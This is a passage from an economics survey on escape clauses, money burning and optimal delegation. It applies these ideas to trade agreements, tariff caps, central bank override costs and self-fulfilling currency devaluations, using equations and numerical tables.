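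A rigid promise isn't a feasible benchmark when temptation has no upper limit, though, because it will eventually break however patient the parties are. Suppose two countries each face these temptations, would both depart in every period without an agreement, and end cooperation after any breach. A transfer of 6 is then self-enforcing at discount factors of at least 0.59, and a lost price of 12 at 0.75 or more. When temptation is even, a rigid promise requires a discount factor of about 0.91 and a transfer of 6 requires only 0.77. In that case, a lost price that the countries sometimes pay either requires more patience than the rigid promise or makes the agreement worth no more than having none.

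### When a party can depart by degrees

In both cases, a party either keeps its whole promise or leaves entirely. When the party can choose how far to depart from its promise, there is less room for waste, which economists call money burning.

*Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) studies a person who plans to save but expects to be tempted to spend. When planning, the person values an outcome at $\theta U(c) + W(k)$, where $c$ is spending now, $k$ is saving for later, and $\theta$ measures how urgent spending turns out to be. When choosing, the person instead maximizes $\theta U(c) + \beta W(k)$, with $\beta$ below 1, and so spends too much. Nobody else can observe $\theta$, so the plan can only limit the available combinations of spending and saving. Burning money means offering a combination that leaves part of the budget unused.

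They show that the best plan is a minimum level of savings, with nothing burned, if the density $f$ of $\theta$ doesn't fall too steeply over the range where the person still has a choice:

$$\frac{\theta f'(\theta)}{f(\theta)} \ge -\frac{2-\beta}{1-\beta}.$$

At $\beta = 0.9$, a mild temptation, the density may fall by up to 11 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in $\theta$. At $\beta = 0.5$, the limit is 3 per cent. If the density falls faster than this, burning money may help, but so may ruling out a range of spending levels. In an example with three levels of need, burning money at the middle level can be worthwhile if that level is rare, because the loss then seldom occurs but still deters people with little need from claiming more.

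Extreme needs alone do not justify waste in this model. If $\theta$ follows the $1/k^2$ distribution, the best plan gives the saver complete freedom when $\beta$ is above one half and no choice otherwise, and it wastes nothing in either case. The saver can spend a little more or a little less, whereas every exit in the numerical cases does the full harm of 6.

The original paper also concluded that the best plan never has to burn money when there are only two levels of need, or at the highest level when need varies continuously. *Comment on “Commitment vs. Flexibility”* (Ambrus and Egorov, 2013) showed that both conclusions can fail. Ambrus and Egorov apply the model to bank deposits and retirement accounts in *Commitment-Flexibility Trade-Off and Withdrawal Penalties*. Many savers withdraw early and pay the penalty, often because they suddenly need cash. The penalty can still be part of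 the best contract, even though it burns money from the saver's initial point of view.

The same question arises whenever one party sets limits for another that is better informed. Ambrus and Egorov (2017) treat the lost price as a bureaucratic expense that comes with certain choices. Amador and Bagwell (2011), in *The Theory of Optimal Delegation with an Application to Tariff Caps*, explain why such an expense can hurt both sides. An employee who expects a lot of paperwork will want more pay to take the job, so the employer bears the cost.

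Whether burning helps depends partly on how much each side cares about getting the action right. In the earlier invented example, pressure is evenly spread between 0 and 1, the efficient level of protection equals the pressure, and the government wants $d$ more than that. The best ceiling is $1-d$, which constrains governments with pressure above $1-2d$. $A$ is the joint loss from a given departure from efficient protection, divided by the government's own loss from an equal departure from its preferred level.

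Suppose the agreement allows slightly more protection, $\varepsilon$, in return for a charge that nobody receives and that only governments with pressure above $g$ will pay. The charge must equal what the extra protection is worth to a government at $g$, which is $\varepsilon\,[g-(1-2d)]$. On average, the extra protection improves the joint payoff by $A/2$ times that amount. This gain exceeds the charge only if $A$ is greater than 2, meaning that the two sides together care more than twice as much about getting the level right as the government does alone. Amador and Bagwell's general conditions give the same threshold.

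Trade agreements don't seem to meet this condition. Amador and Bagwell find that in a linear trade model like Bagwell and Staiger's, the best agreement is a plain ceiling if higher levels of political pressure are at least as likely as lower ones. In the earlier tariff example, all levels of pressure were equally likely, so no wasteful charge can improve on the ceiling of 0.094. The waiting period did slightly better than the ceiling because it is partly a transfer to the exporting country, which benefits while the importing country can't use the clause.

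In *Money burning in the theory of delegation*, Amador and Bagwell (2020) give conditions under which the best contract burns money. They apply the results to a model of cooperation and to quadratic payoffs under several families of distributions.

If the negotiators don't know the distribution at all, they may want to prepare for the worst one. McGovern, Napp and Zheng (2026), in *Prior-Free Delegation*, find that the best rule may then include random outcomes. Both sides dislike the uncertainty, so it works much like burning money. When the informed party always wants more than the other side, the rule lets it choose freely in low states. In intermediate states, each report leads to a different lottery, which helps to separate moderate claims from one another. The most extreme claims, made in high states, all lead to the same lottery.

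Money burning is also a last resort in the procurement model in *On The (Relative) Merits of Money Burning For Optimal Contracting* (Gonzalez-Morin and Martimort, 2026). After a seller reports its costs, the buyer receives private information about them. By burning money, the buyer could obtain the efficient quantity and leave the seller no extra profit, but the waste would cost more than it gained, so adjusting the quantity is usually better. Burning money becomes more attractive when the seller has to commit to a quantity before the buyer's information arrives.

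### A lost price in American trade law

Several renewals of the 1934 law that let American presidents negotiate tariff cuts included a "peril point" provision, under which the Tariff Commission reported how far each tariff could fall without serious harm to domestic producers. The president could cut a tariff below that point but had to explain the decision to Congress. In *Delegation Theory and the Delegation of Tariff-Negotiation Authority*, Bagwell and Amador (2019) suggest that the resulting political burden could be a case of money burning, provided Congress also found the process burdensome.

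The cost seems to have affected negotiations. In the trade talks of 1961 and 1962, the United States didn't match a European offer of 20 per cent cuts because it feared breaching the peril points. It is unclear from this episode whether that restraint protected vulnerable industries or prevented worthwhile tariff cuts. Under the conditions in Bagwell and Amador's model, Congress should set the limits so that the president never wants to pay the price of breaching them.

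### The case against paying the injured party

The injured party may be the best judge of whether an exit was justified, but if it receives the penalty for unjustified exits, it has a reason to dispute every exit. Gonzalez-Morin and Martimort describe a similar problem in a 2003 model by Bentley MacLeod, where only the employer can judge how well an employee has worked. An employer who could save money by reporting poor work would always do so. The contract removes this temptation by making the employer pay the same amount whatever it reports, and destroying part of that amount when performance is at its worst.

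The same method could replace the dispute panel in the earlier example. If the partner judged each exit and was right 80 per cent of the time, a penalty for rejected claims would cost honest governments only a quarter as much as a price on every exit, assuming the payment is lost in both cases. However, because the partner would gain nothing by either lying or telling the truth, even a small grudge could bias its judgement.

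Burning money can also make a party's own reports more credible. *Money Burning Improves Mediated Communication* (Liu and Yu, 2026) shows this for messages sent through a mediator who can require the sender to burn an amount that depends on the report. Burning money helps only when the degree of commitment is intermediate.

The injured party may also profit from the exit. If the agreement fixes the price at 6 and the harm turns out to be 4, the injured party gains 2. An exporter in that position has a reason to provoke an exit, perhaps by shipping more steel when the importing country's mills are already in trouble.

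Tying the payment to the actual harm removes that incentive but leaves the exporter with no reason to limit the harm. In the case with even temptation, suppose the exporter could reduce the harm from 6 to 3 by spending 1 per period on finding other customers. If the price were also 3, the two sides would gain 1.45 per period after that expense, up from 0.8. But an exporter that is always fully compensated would gain nothing from the spending and lose the 1. If the price is lost instead, the exporter bears the harm itself, so it has a reason both to avoid provoking an exit and to prepare for one.

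The party that leaves may also refuse to pay, as it could in Bagwell and Staiger's scheme of side payments. A price that is simply lost has the same problem if it is due after the exit. The price has to be unavoidable, like the cost of an investigation that must come before any exit.

Finally, the parties may be unable or unwilling to pay in cash. Amador and Bagwell note that governments rarely pay each other money to resolve WTO disputes.

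### Retaliation is partly a transfer

Retaliation can replace cash, but the party that left loses more than the injured party gains. Let $\lambda$ be the share of the price that reaches the injured party. An exit then changes the joint payoff by $b - (1-\lambda)p - h$. The table shows the best price and the gain per period in the two numerical cases.

| Share that reaches the injured party | Even temptation: best price | Gain | Extreme temptation: best price | Gain |
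|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 0.80 | 6 | 0.167 |
| 80% | 6.7 | 0.33 | 6.7 | 0.135 |
| 50% | none worth using | 0 | 8 | 0.094 |
| 0% | none worth using | 0 | 12 | 0.042 |

When temptation is evenly distributed, losing a fifth of the price more than halves the gain from the escape clause, and no price is worth using unless more than 60 per cent of it reaches the injured party. More waste is tolerable in the extreme case because exits are rare and valuable.

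When some of the price is lost, the best price is higher than the harm, but the injured party receives less than full compensation. If the harm is 6 and 80 per cent of the price reaches the injured party, the best price for leaving is 6.7 and the injured party receives 5.3. This is consistent with Beshkar's finding that exporters who can insist on full compensation will cause too much retaliation.

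The share that reaches the injured party also depends on how severe the retaliation is. In Bagwell and Staiger's model, a government under no political pressure that raises its tariff from zero to 0.01 gains about 93 per cent of what its partner loses. At 0.05, the tariff it would choose for its own benefit, it gains 59 per cent. At 0.1 it gains nothing. Mild retaliation therefore works almost like a cash payment, but most of the loss from harsh retaliation benefits no one. A country too small to influence world prices can't gain from a retaliatory tariff in this way.

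Limão and Saggi (2008) compare retaliation with fines in *Tariff Retaliation versus Financial Compensation in the Enforcement of International Trade Agreements*. Fines compensate the injured country more efficiently, but the other government has to be willing to pay them. If it pays only because it fears retaliatory tariffs, fines support no more cooperation than retaliation does. A bond deposited in advance with a third party avoids this problem, much as a software contract can hold a deposit to cover a penalty. Bonds could especially help small countries, which can't credibly threaten to retaliate. But a government has to find the money for the bond when it signs, even if it never uses the escape clause.

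## Can limits on permitted actions do the work of a price?

Whoever writes the rules can decide which actions to allow, even when nobody can pay cash or post a bond. Economists call this the delegation problem, and Bengt Holmström first analysed it in 1977. A principal has authority over a decision, but an agent knows more about the circumstances and wants something different. The principal chooses a set of permitted actions, and the agent takes the one it likes best. In a trade agreement, the two governments jointly act as the principal when they sign, and the importing government is later the agent.

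In the notation of the earlier example, the principal wants an action equal to $s$, the strength of the agent's case, which lies between 0 and 1. The agent wants $s + d$, where $d$ is its bias. The principal's loss is again the squared distance between the action and $s$.

### When a ceiling is enough

If $s$ is evenly spread, the best ceiling is $1-d$. The principal could also forbid some actions below the ceiling. Suppose it removes every action within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of some level $c$. Agents who wanted slightly less than $c$ now drop to $c-\varepsilon$, which helps the principal, while those who wanted slightly more jump to $c+\varepsilon$, which hurts it. Let $f$ be the density of $s$ among these agents and $f'$ its slope. The principal's loss then changes by about

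$$\frac{2\varepsilon^3}{3}\,(f + d f').$$

The first term is the cost of less precise actions. The second is negative if the density is falling, because more agents then move down than up. Removing actions therefore doesn't help as long as

$$\frac{f'}{f} > -\frac{1}{d}.$$

According to *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023), a plain ceiling is the best rule for an informed agent under this condition. With a bias of 0.2, the condition allows the density to fall by up to 5 per cent for each rise of 0.01 in $s$, compared with 2 per cent for a bias of 0.5. A ceiling therefore suits more distributions when the two sides' interests are closer. This fits the finding in *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) that a single unbroken range of permitted actions is best when preferences are sufficiently aligned.

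Amador and Bagwell extend the result to payoffs that aren't quadratic. If stronger cases are at least as likely as weaker ones, a ceiling is best in many settings as long as the agent's payoff never curves more than twice as sharply as the principal's. Curvature matters because a gap in the permitted actions makes the agent's actions more variable, which a principal whose payoff curves sharply dislikes. The condition covers Bagwell and Staiger's trade model. It also covers a model in which tariffs shift profits between firms with distinct products, provided the elasticity of substitution between products is at least 3. Amador and Bagwell cite estimates of about 4.6 and 9.3.

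Amador and Bagwell show that, under their conditions, no escape clause that leaves a gap between permitted tariffs can improve on the best ceiling. This includes the earlier clause, which permits tariffs up to 0.094 or exactly 0.141.

### When emergencies stand apart

A gap in the permitted actions can work very well if ordinary needs and emergencies are far apart. *Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) gives an example in which the agent wants an action of 0.5 in ordinary times and 1 in emergencies, each of which occurs half the time. The principal always wants 0.1 less. If the principal permits only 0.4 and 0.9, the agent chooses 0.4 in ordinary times, because 0.9 is much more than it wants, and 0.9 in emergencies. The principal gets its ideal action both times. The best ceiling, 0.9, would let the agent take 0.5 in ordinary times, giving the principal an average loss of 0.005.

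The gap does the work of a price here, and an agent with a strong case gives up very little.

But the principal has to know where the ordinary needs lie. If the agent wanted 0.7 and the principal wanted 0.6, the agent would choose 0.9 over 0.4, and the principal would lose 0.09. Under the ceiling, the agent would choose 0.7, and the principal would lose only 0.01.

Ball and Gao find a different use for a gap in the permitted actions. Their agent starts out uninformed and has to make an effort to learn the circumstances. Forbidding the action it would choose while uninformed, along with those close to it, makes the agent worse off if it stays uninformed, so it investigates more. When the agent's bias is small, the best rule includes such a gap.

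### When nobody knows how often emergencies occur

Negotiators may have no idea how often strong cases will arise. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), which incorporates the draft by McGovern and colleagues, looks for the rule with the smallest worst-case regret when the principal knows the bias and the range of $s$, but not how likely any value is. Regret is the principal's expected loss compared with what it could achieve if it knew $s$.

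No fixed set of permitted actions does well by this standard. If the agent's choice responds to $s$ at all, the principal loses at least $d^2$ in some case, just as it would if the agent were free to choose any action. The only alternative is to fix the action at 1/2, which loses 1/4 in the most extreme cases. With a bias of 1/2, both options have a worst-case regret of 1/4.

Choosing between two rules at random lowers this to 3/16. With probability 1/3, the agent must take the action 1/4, and with probability 2/3, it may choose any action from 1/2 to 1.

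| Strength of the case ($s$) | Loss if the action must be 1/4 | Loss if the agent chooses from 1/2 to 1 | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.063 | 0.250 | 0.188 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.167 |
| 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.250 | 0.188 |
| 0.75 | 0.250 | 0.063 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.563 | 0 | 0.188 |

The strict rule loses most in strong cases and the loose rule loses most in weak ones, so the mixture's loss is always smaller than the worst loss under either rule.

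### The gap as a hurdle

The best rule of all combines a default action, a forbidden gap above it and, some of the time, a range of larger actions with random limits. The default is

$$a_0 = d\left(1-\tfrac12 e^{\,1-1/d}\right),$$

the gap runs from $a_0$ to at least $2d-a_0$, and the worst-case regret is $a_0^2$.

| Bias ($d$) | Default | Lowest action above the gap | Worst-case regret | Worst-case regret of the best fixed set |
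|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.198 | 0.202 | 0.039 | 0.040 |
| 0.5 | 0.408 | 0.592 | 0.166 | 0.250 |
| 0.8 | 0.488 | 1.112 | 0.239 | 0.250 |

With a bias of 0.5, an agent with no case for an exception ($s=0$) prefers an action of 0.5. The default and the upper edge of the gap are equally far from 0.5, so the agent has no reason to leave the default. If actions in the gap were permitted, it would take 0.5.

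Raising the floor of the upper range means the agent needs a stronger case to leave the default. It leaves only if the action it wants is closer to the floor than to the default. With a floor of 0.8, its case must be stronger than about 0.1, and with a floor of 1, stronger than about 0.2. These thresholds are low because an agent with such a large bias wants an action well above the default even when its case is weak.

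The rule therefore also has to withhold the upper range fairly often. Solving the equations for He and colleagues' version with a bias of 0.5 shows that the agent is allowed only the default about 46 per cent of the time. About 43 per cent of the time, the agent may also choose from a range that starts somewhere between 0.592 and 1 and ends at 1. The remaining 11 per cent of the time, the only alternative to the default is a single action above 1, which is more than the principal would ever want. Like the unchecked high option in Halac and Yared's work, this action attracts only agents with fairly strong cases.

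The randomness is there to stop agents from exaggerating. Let $\mu(s)$ be the average action for a case of strength $s$, and $\tau(s)$ its variance. For the agent to act on its true case, they must satisfy

$$\tau'(s) = 2\,\big(s+d-\mu(s)\big)\,\mu'(s).$$

As long as the average action is below what the agent wants, raising the average requires more variance, which both sides dislike. At $s=0$ the variance would deter nobody, so the best rule has no variance there. The default and the gap are therefore the same in every draw. A randomly chosen unbroken range couldn't achieve this, because a range that included both the default and larger actions would also include the actions in the gap.

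The same rule works if the principal knows only the largest possible bias, since a smaller bias never increases the loss under it. But the result depends on the two sides disagreeing even when the case is weak. If they nearly agree when the case is weak and disagree more as $s$ grows, the best rule lets the agent choose freely at the low end and sets a random ceiling, with no gap.

### Deciding whether to apply

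The principal can run the same lottery in two steps. It first draws the floor of the upper range and announces it. The agent then either keeps the default or applies for discretion. A second lottery approves applications with a fixed probability, about 54 per cent for a bias of 0.5. If approved, the agent chooses from the range; otherwise it goes back to the default.

A rejected agent is no worse off than one that never applied, so the chance of approval doesn't affect who applies. The announced floor does affect who applies, so the agent has to see it before deciding whether to apply. If it couldn't, it would compare the default with an average of all possible floors, and the outcomes would differ.

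This approval step examines no evidence, unlike an investigation or a dispute panel, and the lottery rejects strong requests as often as weak ones. As in Halac and Yared's scheme, the principal also has to keep to the rule, even if both sides would later prefer a compromise inside the gap.

He and his colleagues compare this to the way companies make managers clear a hurdle before committing large sums to a project. They suggest such hurdles could help explain why firms' capital spending tends to be either very low or fairly high. Economists usually attribute this pattern to fixed costs of adjusting capital, so the pattern alone is weak evidence for the theory.

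An agent may face many such decisions, and a principal can link them, for instance through a budget of permitted departures. The waiting period between safeguards also links decisions over time, and its advantage depended on how political pressure was distributed. McGovern and colleagues consider a principal that doesn't know how often strong cases arise or whether they tend to arise together. This principal gains nothing by linking decisions if preferences are sufficiently similar across them.

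### When the average is known

Jia studies a principal who knows the average strength of the case but nothing else about its distribution. If that average is greater than the agent's bias, the best rule leaves no gap in the permitted actions. The principal draws a ceiling at random and announces it, and the agent may choose any action up to that ceiling.

On the scale used here, the ceiling lies between the average case and 1, and half the time it is exactly 1. The table compares what the principal can guarantee when the bias is 0.25. In the second and third rows, the average case is 0.5.

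| What the principal knows | Best rule | Largest possible average loss | With the best fixed set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the range of cases | Default of 0.244, gap up to 0.256, random range above | 0.059 | 0.063 |
| The average case | Random ceiling between 0.5 and 1 | 0.054 | 0.063 |
| That cases are evenly spread | Fixed ceiling of 0.75 | 0.042 | 0.042 |

The gap protects the principal if most cases are weak. If the average is well above the bias, most cases can't be weak, so the principal can let the agent have its way in the weak cases that do occur. When the average is below the bias, random ceilings alone are no longer best, because the rule also has to keep the agent below the action it wants in the weakest cases. The most damaging average for a principal that knows only the range is just below the bias, at 0.244 in this example.

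Governments are unlikely to let a lottery set their tariff limits, and Jia acknowledges that lotteries over legal caps are uncommon. Jia notes that a lender can get the same effect by giving comparable loans different terms. Trade negotiators could similarly set different ceilings for comparable products, as long as the differences were unrelated to the pressure each industry exerts.

### What a payment adds

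If the agent can pay, the principal doesn't need a gap, a lottery or any knowledge of how often emergencies occur. Suppose the agent pays $2d$ for each unit of action. It then chooses $a$ to minimise

$$(a-s-d)^2 + 2da,$$

and the best choice is $a = s$, exactly what the principal wants in every case. With a bias of 0.5, the worst-case regret falls from 0.166 to zero, provided the payment goes to the principal and isn't lost. If the principal knew only that the bias was between 0 and 0.5, it could set the charge for a bias of 0.25. The action would then be off by at most 0.25, for a loss of at most 0.063.

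A payment also compensates the injured party and lets an agent with a moderate case make a moderate departure. A gap in the permitted actions does neither, so an agent with a moderate case has to depart either less or more than it wants. But a gap doesn't require anyone to collect a payment. The others only need to see which action the agent took and have some way to punish it for taking a forbidden one.

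This advantage of payments shrinks if part of the money is lost in the transfer. Amador and Bagwell show that a payment improves on a ceiling if little enough is lost, but not if the loss is very large. In the earlier example with evenly spread cases, if the two sides together care as much about getting the action right as the agent does alone, a charge for going slightly above the ceiling creates a joint gain of only half the charge. The charge is then worth having only if more than half of it reaches the other side.

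A gap in the permitted actions also works only if departures come in different sizes and the agent can find one too large. A government that wants to raise a tariff, for example, may still find a large increase excessive. But a party that can only stay or leave has no small departure for the rule to forbid, and an agent that always wants more will willingly take a departure larger than those the gap rules out.

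## How does a cost of overriding the rule discipline a central bank?

A government that has handed monetary policy to a central bank can still overrule it. Overruling the bank is a form of exit, and its cost is whatever the government loses by doing so.

Governments give up this power because of a problem like the one on the flood plain. Unions and firms agree wages before they know what inflation will be. Unexpected inflation then makes labour cheaper in real terms and raises employment, so the government is tempted to cause it. Unions and firms foresee this and agree higher wages. The result is higher inflation with no extra jobs, which economists call the inflation bias.

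Let $\pi$ be inflation, $\pi^e$ the inflation that wage-setters expect, and $u$ a shock that lowers output. Output relative to its natural level is $y = \pi - \pi^e - u$. The government would like output to be $\bar y$ above that level and inflation to be zero, so its loss is $(y-\bar y)^2 + \tau\pi^2$, where $\tau$ measures its dislike of inflation. If $x = \pi^e + \bar y + u$ stands for the total pressure to inflate, the loss becomes

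$$(\pi - x)^2 + \tau\pi^2,$$

and the government's preferred inflation rate is $x/(1+\tau)$.

In an invented example, $\bar y$ is 3 and $\tau$ is 1. There is no shock in 90 per cent of years, a severe recession ($u = 12$) in 5 per cent and an equally severe boom ($u = -12$) in 5 per cent. A government with full discretion creates inflation of 3 in ordinary years, and its average loss is 25.2. A rigid promise of zero inflation lowers the loss only to 23.4, because the government cannot respond to recessions.

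### A simple rule with discretion in extreme cases

*Monetary Policy Strategies* (Flood and Isard, 1989) considers a central bank that doesn't know the right model of the economy or how likely different shocks are. The bank can't write a rule for every case, and waiting until it knows enough to write one for a rare shock would be harmful. The paper recommends combining discretion with a simple rule that outsiders can check. If the bank in the example keeps inflation at zero in ordinary years and uses discretion in severe recessions and booms, the average loss falls to 16.7.

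Flood and Isard assumed that the bank would drop the rule for recessions and booms of the same size. Lohmann (1990) corrected this in a comment also titled *Monetary Policy Strategies*. Alexius (1996) explains in *Inflation Rules with Consistent Escape Clauses* that these symmetric cut-offs are inconsistent if the government wants output above its natural level.

Such a government wants some inflation even in an ordinary year. A recession strengthens that desire, while a boom has to offset it before giving the government a reason to abandon the rule. If abandoning the rule costs the government in the example 18, it would do so in any recession with a shock above about 2.8, but only in booms with a shock above about 9.2.

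The government also needs a reason to keep the rule in ordinary years. Obstfeld shows that a fixed cost of leaving the rule can provide one if it falls on the policymaker and not on society, like a salary cut that goes into the public budget. In the example, a cost between 5 and 39 works if people expect the government to keep the rule in ordinary years, though Obstfeld shows that worse expectations can also be self-fulfilling. If society bears the cost too, even the lowest workable cost raises the average loss from 16.7 to 17.2.

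### A banker who gives way

Lohmann's 1992 paper, *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy*, builds on Kenneth Rogoff's proposal that a government appoint a "conservative" central banker, one who dislikes inflation more than the government does. Such a banker keeps inflation lower but also does less to counter recessions. In Lohmann's model, the government can override the banker at a cost $c$. The steps below follow the restatement of the model in *Macroeconomics and Politics Revisited* (Lossani, Natale and Tirelli, 1996).

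The banker has a higher weight on inflation, $\tau_B$, and would choose $x/(1+\tau_B)$ if left alone. Any inflation rate other than the government's own choice gives the government an extra loss of

$$(1+\tau)\left(\pi - \frac{x}{1+\tau}\right)^2.$$

The government overrides the banker if this is more than $c$. The banker can prevent that by keeping inflation within $\sqrt{c/(1+\tau)}$ of what the government wants. Both prefer a compromise to an override, so the banker's best response is

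$$\pi = \begin{cases} \dfrac{x}{1+\tau_B} & \text{if } |x| \le X,\\[2ex] \dfrac{x}{1+\tau} - \sqrt{\dfrac{c}{1+\tau}} & \text{if } x > X,\\[2ex] \dfrac{x}{1+\tau} + \sqrt{\dfrac{c}{1+\tau}} & \text{if } x < -X, \end{cases} \qquad X = \frac{(1+\tau_B)\sqrt{c(1+\tau)}}{\tau_B-\tau}.$$

When the pressure is below $X$, the government and the banker disagree too little for overriding to be worth its cost $c$, so the banker does what it prefers. Above $X$, the banker concedes just enough to make the government indifferent between overriding and accepting. The banker's response has no sudden jump, and in this model only one expected inflation rate is consistent with it.

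Suppose the banker in the example puts a weight of 3 on inflation and the cost of overriding is 4.5, so $X$ is 6. In an ordinary year the pressure is about 4.1, and the banker sets inflation at 1.0, although the government would like 2.1. In a severe recession the pressure is about 16.1. The banker wants inflation of 4.0 and the government wants 8.1, so the banker sets 6.6, the lowest rate the government will accept.

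| Cost of overriding | Average inflation | Inflation in a severe recession | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 25.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 8.1 | 20.7 |
| 2.2 | 1.1 | 7.0 | 17.9 |
| 4.5 | 1.1 | 6.6 | 18.1 |
| 12.5 | 1.1 | 5.6 | 18.5 |
| 32 or more | 1.0 | 4.0 | 19.0 |

If overriding costs nothing, the banker has to do whatever the government wants, and the inflation bias returns in full. A small cost helps a lot because it lets the banker hold inflation slightly below the government's choice, except in a severe boom. This lowers expected inflation but makes little difference to how well policy fits the shock. If the cost is prohibitive, the banker does too little in a severe recession. Lowering the cost so that the banker has to give way only in severe recessions hardly affects expected inflation, because such recessions are rare. The best cost in the example is just over 2, the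 lowest that lets the banker set policy freely in ordinary years.

Choosing a milder banker works less well than allowing an override. Without an override, the best banker has a weight of about 2.65, and the average loss is still almost 19. The override also makes a stricter banker worth having. With a weight of 5, the average loss is 19.8 if the government can never override the banker, but 17.4 if it can and the cost of overriding is set at its best level.

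### No overrides at any cost

The government in the table never overrides the banker, whatever the cost. The number of overrides is therefore the same for a bank that obeys the government every year, one that gives way only in a crisis, and one that never gives way. The banks differ in how they respond to large shocks. At a cost of 4.5, inflation in a severe recession is 2.6 points higher than if overriding were impossible, because the banker gives way to the threat of an override.

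A later article, *Why Do Institutions Matter?* (Lohmann 2003), describes this flexibility as having zero cost because the government never incurs the cost of an override. But a banker who gives way only until the government is indifferent about overriding leaves it exactly as badly off as if it had incurred $c$ and chosen inflation itself. In a crisis, the government therefore loses as much from the unused override as from a deadweight cost of the same size, which is why raising the cost above 2.2 increases the average loss in the table.

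The banker also has to know how much an override would cost the government. If the banker believes the cost is 4.5 when it is actually 2.2, it will set inflation at 6.6 in a severe recession and the government will overrule it. Real governments and bankers make such mistakes, so an occasional override doesn't show that the arrangement has failed.

A published limit might help discipline the central bank. *Inflation Range Targets with Hard Edges* proposes giving the bank complete independence while inflation stays within a set range. If a large shock pushes inflation outside that range, the government may overrule the bank unless the bank changes its policy to meet the government's concerns.

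A government may also put off adopting or abandoning a rule because it can still do so later. *Dynamic Commitment and Incomplete Policy Rules* (Haubrich and Ritter, 1995) treats either decision like an investment that is costly to reverse. In their numerical example, a permanent rule is better than permanent discretion whatever the current shock. Yet a government that can still adopt the rule next year chooses discretion about 30 per cent of the time. By the same logic, a government that already has a rule is slow to abandon it, and slower still when the future is more uncertain.

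Attempts to influence central banks are common. *The Central Bank Strikes Back!* (Camous and Matveev, 2022) cites a study by Carola Binder of 118 central banks, 39 per cent of which came under political pressure at least once between 2010 and 2018. That figure doesn't show how many gave way. For the United States, Lossani and colleagues cite work by Thomas Havrilesky that links the state of the economy to political pressure on the Federal Reserve, and links that pressure to changes in monetary policy. This is consistent with a central bank that is independent in normal times and gives way in bad ones.

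Lossani and colleagues also use the model to explain why American output tends to fall after Republican presidential victories but doesn't clearly rise after Democratic ones. Under either party, a strict banker keeps inflation below what wage-setters expected, and gives way to a Democratic president only after a large shock. But they get this pattern by assuming suitable parameter values, so the result shows that the model can fit the evidence but doesn't test the model.

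### Who keeps the cost in place?

The government that appoints the banker also writes the law that makes overriding costly. If it could repeal that law at a cost of $r$, it would never incur more than $r$ to override the banker, so the effective cost of overriding would be the smaller of $c$ and $r$.

In the 2003 article, Lohmann argues that the cost comes from how other people react. Dismissing a central banker is front-page news. Voters may then turn against the government, wage-setters may demand higher wages, and investors may move their money abroad. Lohmann calls these audience costs. The government can't abolish them by decree, since a decree abolishing the bank's independence would alarm the same people. Some of these reactions also don't depend on a promise to punish the government. For example, wage-setters who expect more inflation ask for higher wages to protect themselves.

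But an audience may be unable to tell a justified override from an unjustified one. Lohmann gives the example of France, which had tied the franc to the German mark. After German unification, Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, set interest rates to suit German conditions, and France might have been justified in breaking the link. French voters would have noticed a devaluation but probably wouldn't have understood the reasons for it. Specialists can tell a good excuse from a bad one, but there are too few of them to threaten a government at an election. From 1973 the Bundesbank announced a money supply target every year and regularly missed it. It explained each miss to the specialists who followed the bank, and its reputation didn't suffer.

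Germany's regional governments were also a separate audience for changes to the Bundesbank's law. They appointed most members of its council and controlled the second house of parliament, which had to consent to such changes. The federal government was still able to restructure the central bank in 1957 and 1992, but only after delays and political concessions.

A government may even want to keep the cost of overriding high. Dziuda and Pflueger (2026) model voters who judge a government's competence by inflation and unemployment. An inflation-averse central bank improves the government's chance of re-election, so governments prefer a stricter central banker than is best for society. This preference makes repeal less likely, but it also suggests elected governments may make their central banks too independent.

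### When the penalty is limited

If the cost of breaking a rule is capped, the rule may have to be less demanding. Camous and Matveev measure a rule's credibility by the minimum cost of breaking it that would make the central bank keep it. In their model, the bank can lower that minimum by promising somewhat more inflation than would be ideal, because it then gains less by breaking the promise.

Halac and Yared (2022), in *Fiscal Rules and Discretion Under Limited Enforcement*, study the same difficulty for limits on government deficits. The government in their model is biased towards spending and has private information about how much the spending is needed. Nobody checks its claims, unlike in their work on verified escapes. Society can only penalise a government that breaks the rule, and the penalty is limited in size and also hurts society.

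"Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Limited Enforcement" shows that the best rule uses either no penalty or the largest one available. Under a condition on how spending needs are distributed, this rule is a deficit limit with the largest penalty for any breach. If no outside body enforces the rule, the penalty is a temporary period of overspending that later governments must be willing to carry out.

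Halac and Yared show that under the best rule, governments break this limit in extreme circumstances if the available penalty is weak and such circumstances are rare. A limit strict enough for ordinary years is then too tight for a government in an extreme emergency, but loosening it for everyone would do more harm than an occasional penalty. There is no banker to give way first, so the government breaks the limit openly and society bears the penalty.

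## When can an exit option cause the crisis it was meant for?

In most of the models so far, a party's temptation to leave comes from outside, for example from a recession or a protectionist lobby. But it can also depend on whether others expect the party to leave. In Obstfeld's 1991 model of fixed exchange rates, an escape clause can therefore help cause the emergencies it was meant for.

The government in the model has promised to hold its currency at a fixed rate against a foreign one, an arrangement called a peg. If it devalues, it suffers a fixed personal cost, such as a loss of political standing. In each period, workers and firms first set wages based on the devaluation they expect. Then a shock hits employment. The government sees the shock and devalues if the gain exceeds the cost.

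As in the central bank model, the total pressure on the government is $x = \pi^e + \bar y + u$. Here $\pi^e$ is expected devaluation, $\bar y$ the extra employment the government wants, and $u$ the shock. Keeping the peg costs the government $x^2$. If it abandons the peg, it devalues by $\lambda x$, where $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how readily it gives in to pressure. That reduces its loss to $(1-\lambda)x^2$, so with a personal cost of $c$ it devalues when

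$$\lambda\,(\pi^e + \bar y + u)^2 > c.$$

Expecting a devaluation adds to the pressure to devalue. Workers who expect one ask for higher wages. If the government then keeps the peg, labour is too expensive and firms employ fewer people. With unemployment higher, a milder shock is enough to make devaluation worthwhile. Devaluation therefore becomes more likely, which justifies the higher wages.

### One cost, several outcomes

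Wage-setters in the model are right on average. If the government devalues with probability $q$, and the average shock when it does so is $m$, expected devaluation must satisfy

$$\pi^e = q\lambda\,(\pi^e + \bar y + m), \quad\text{so}\quad \pi^e = \frac{q\lambda\,(\bar y + m)}{1 - q\lambda}.$$

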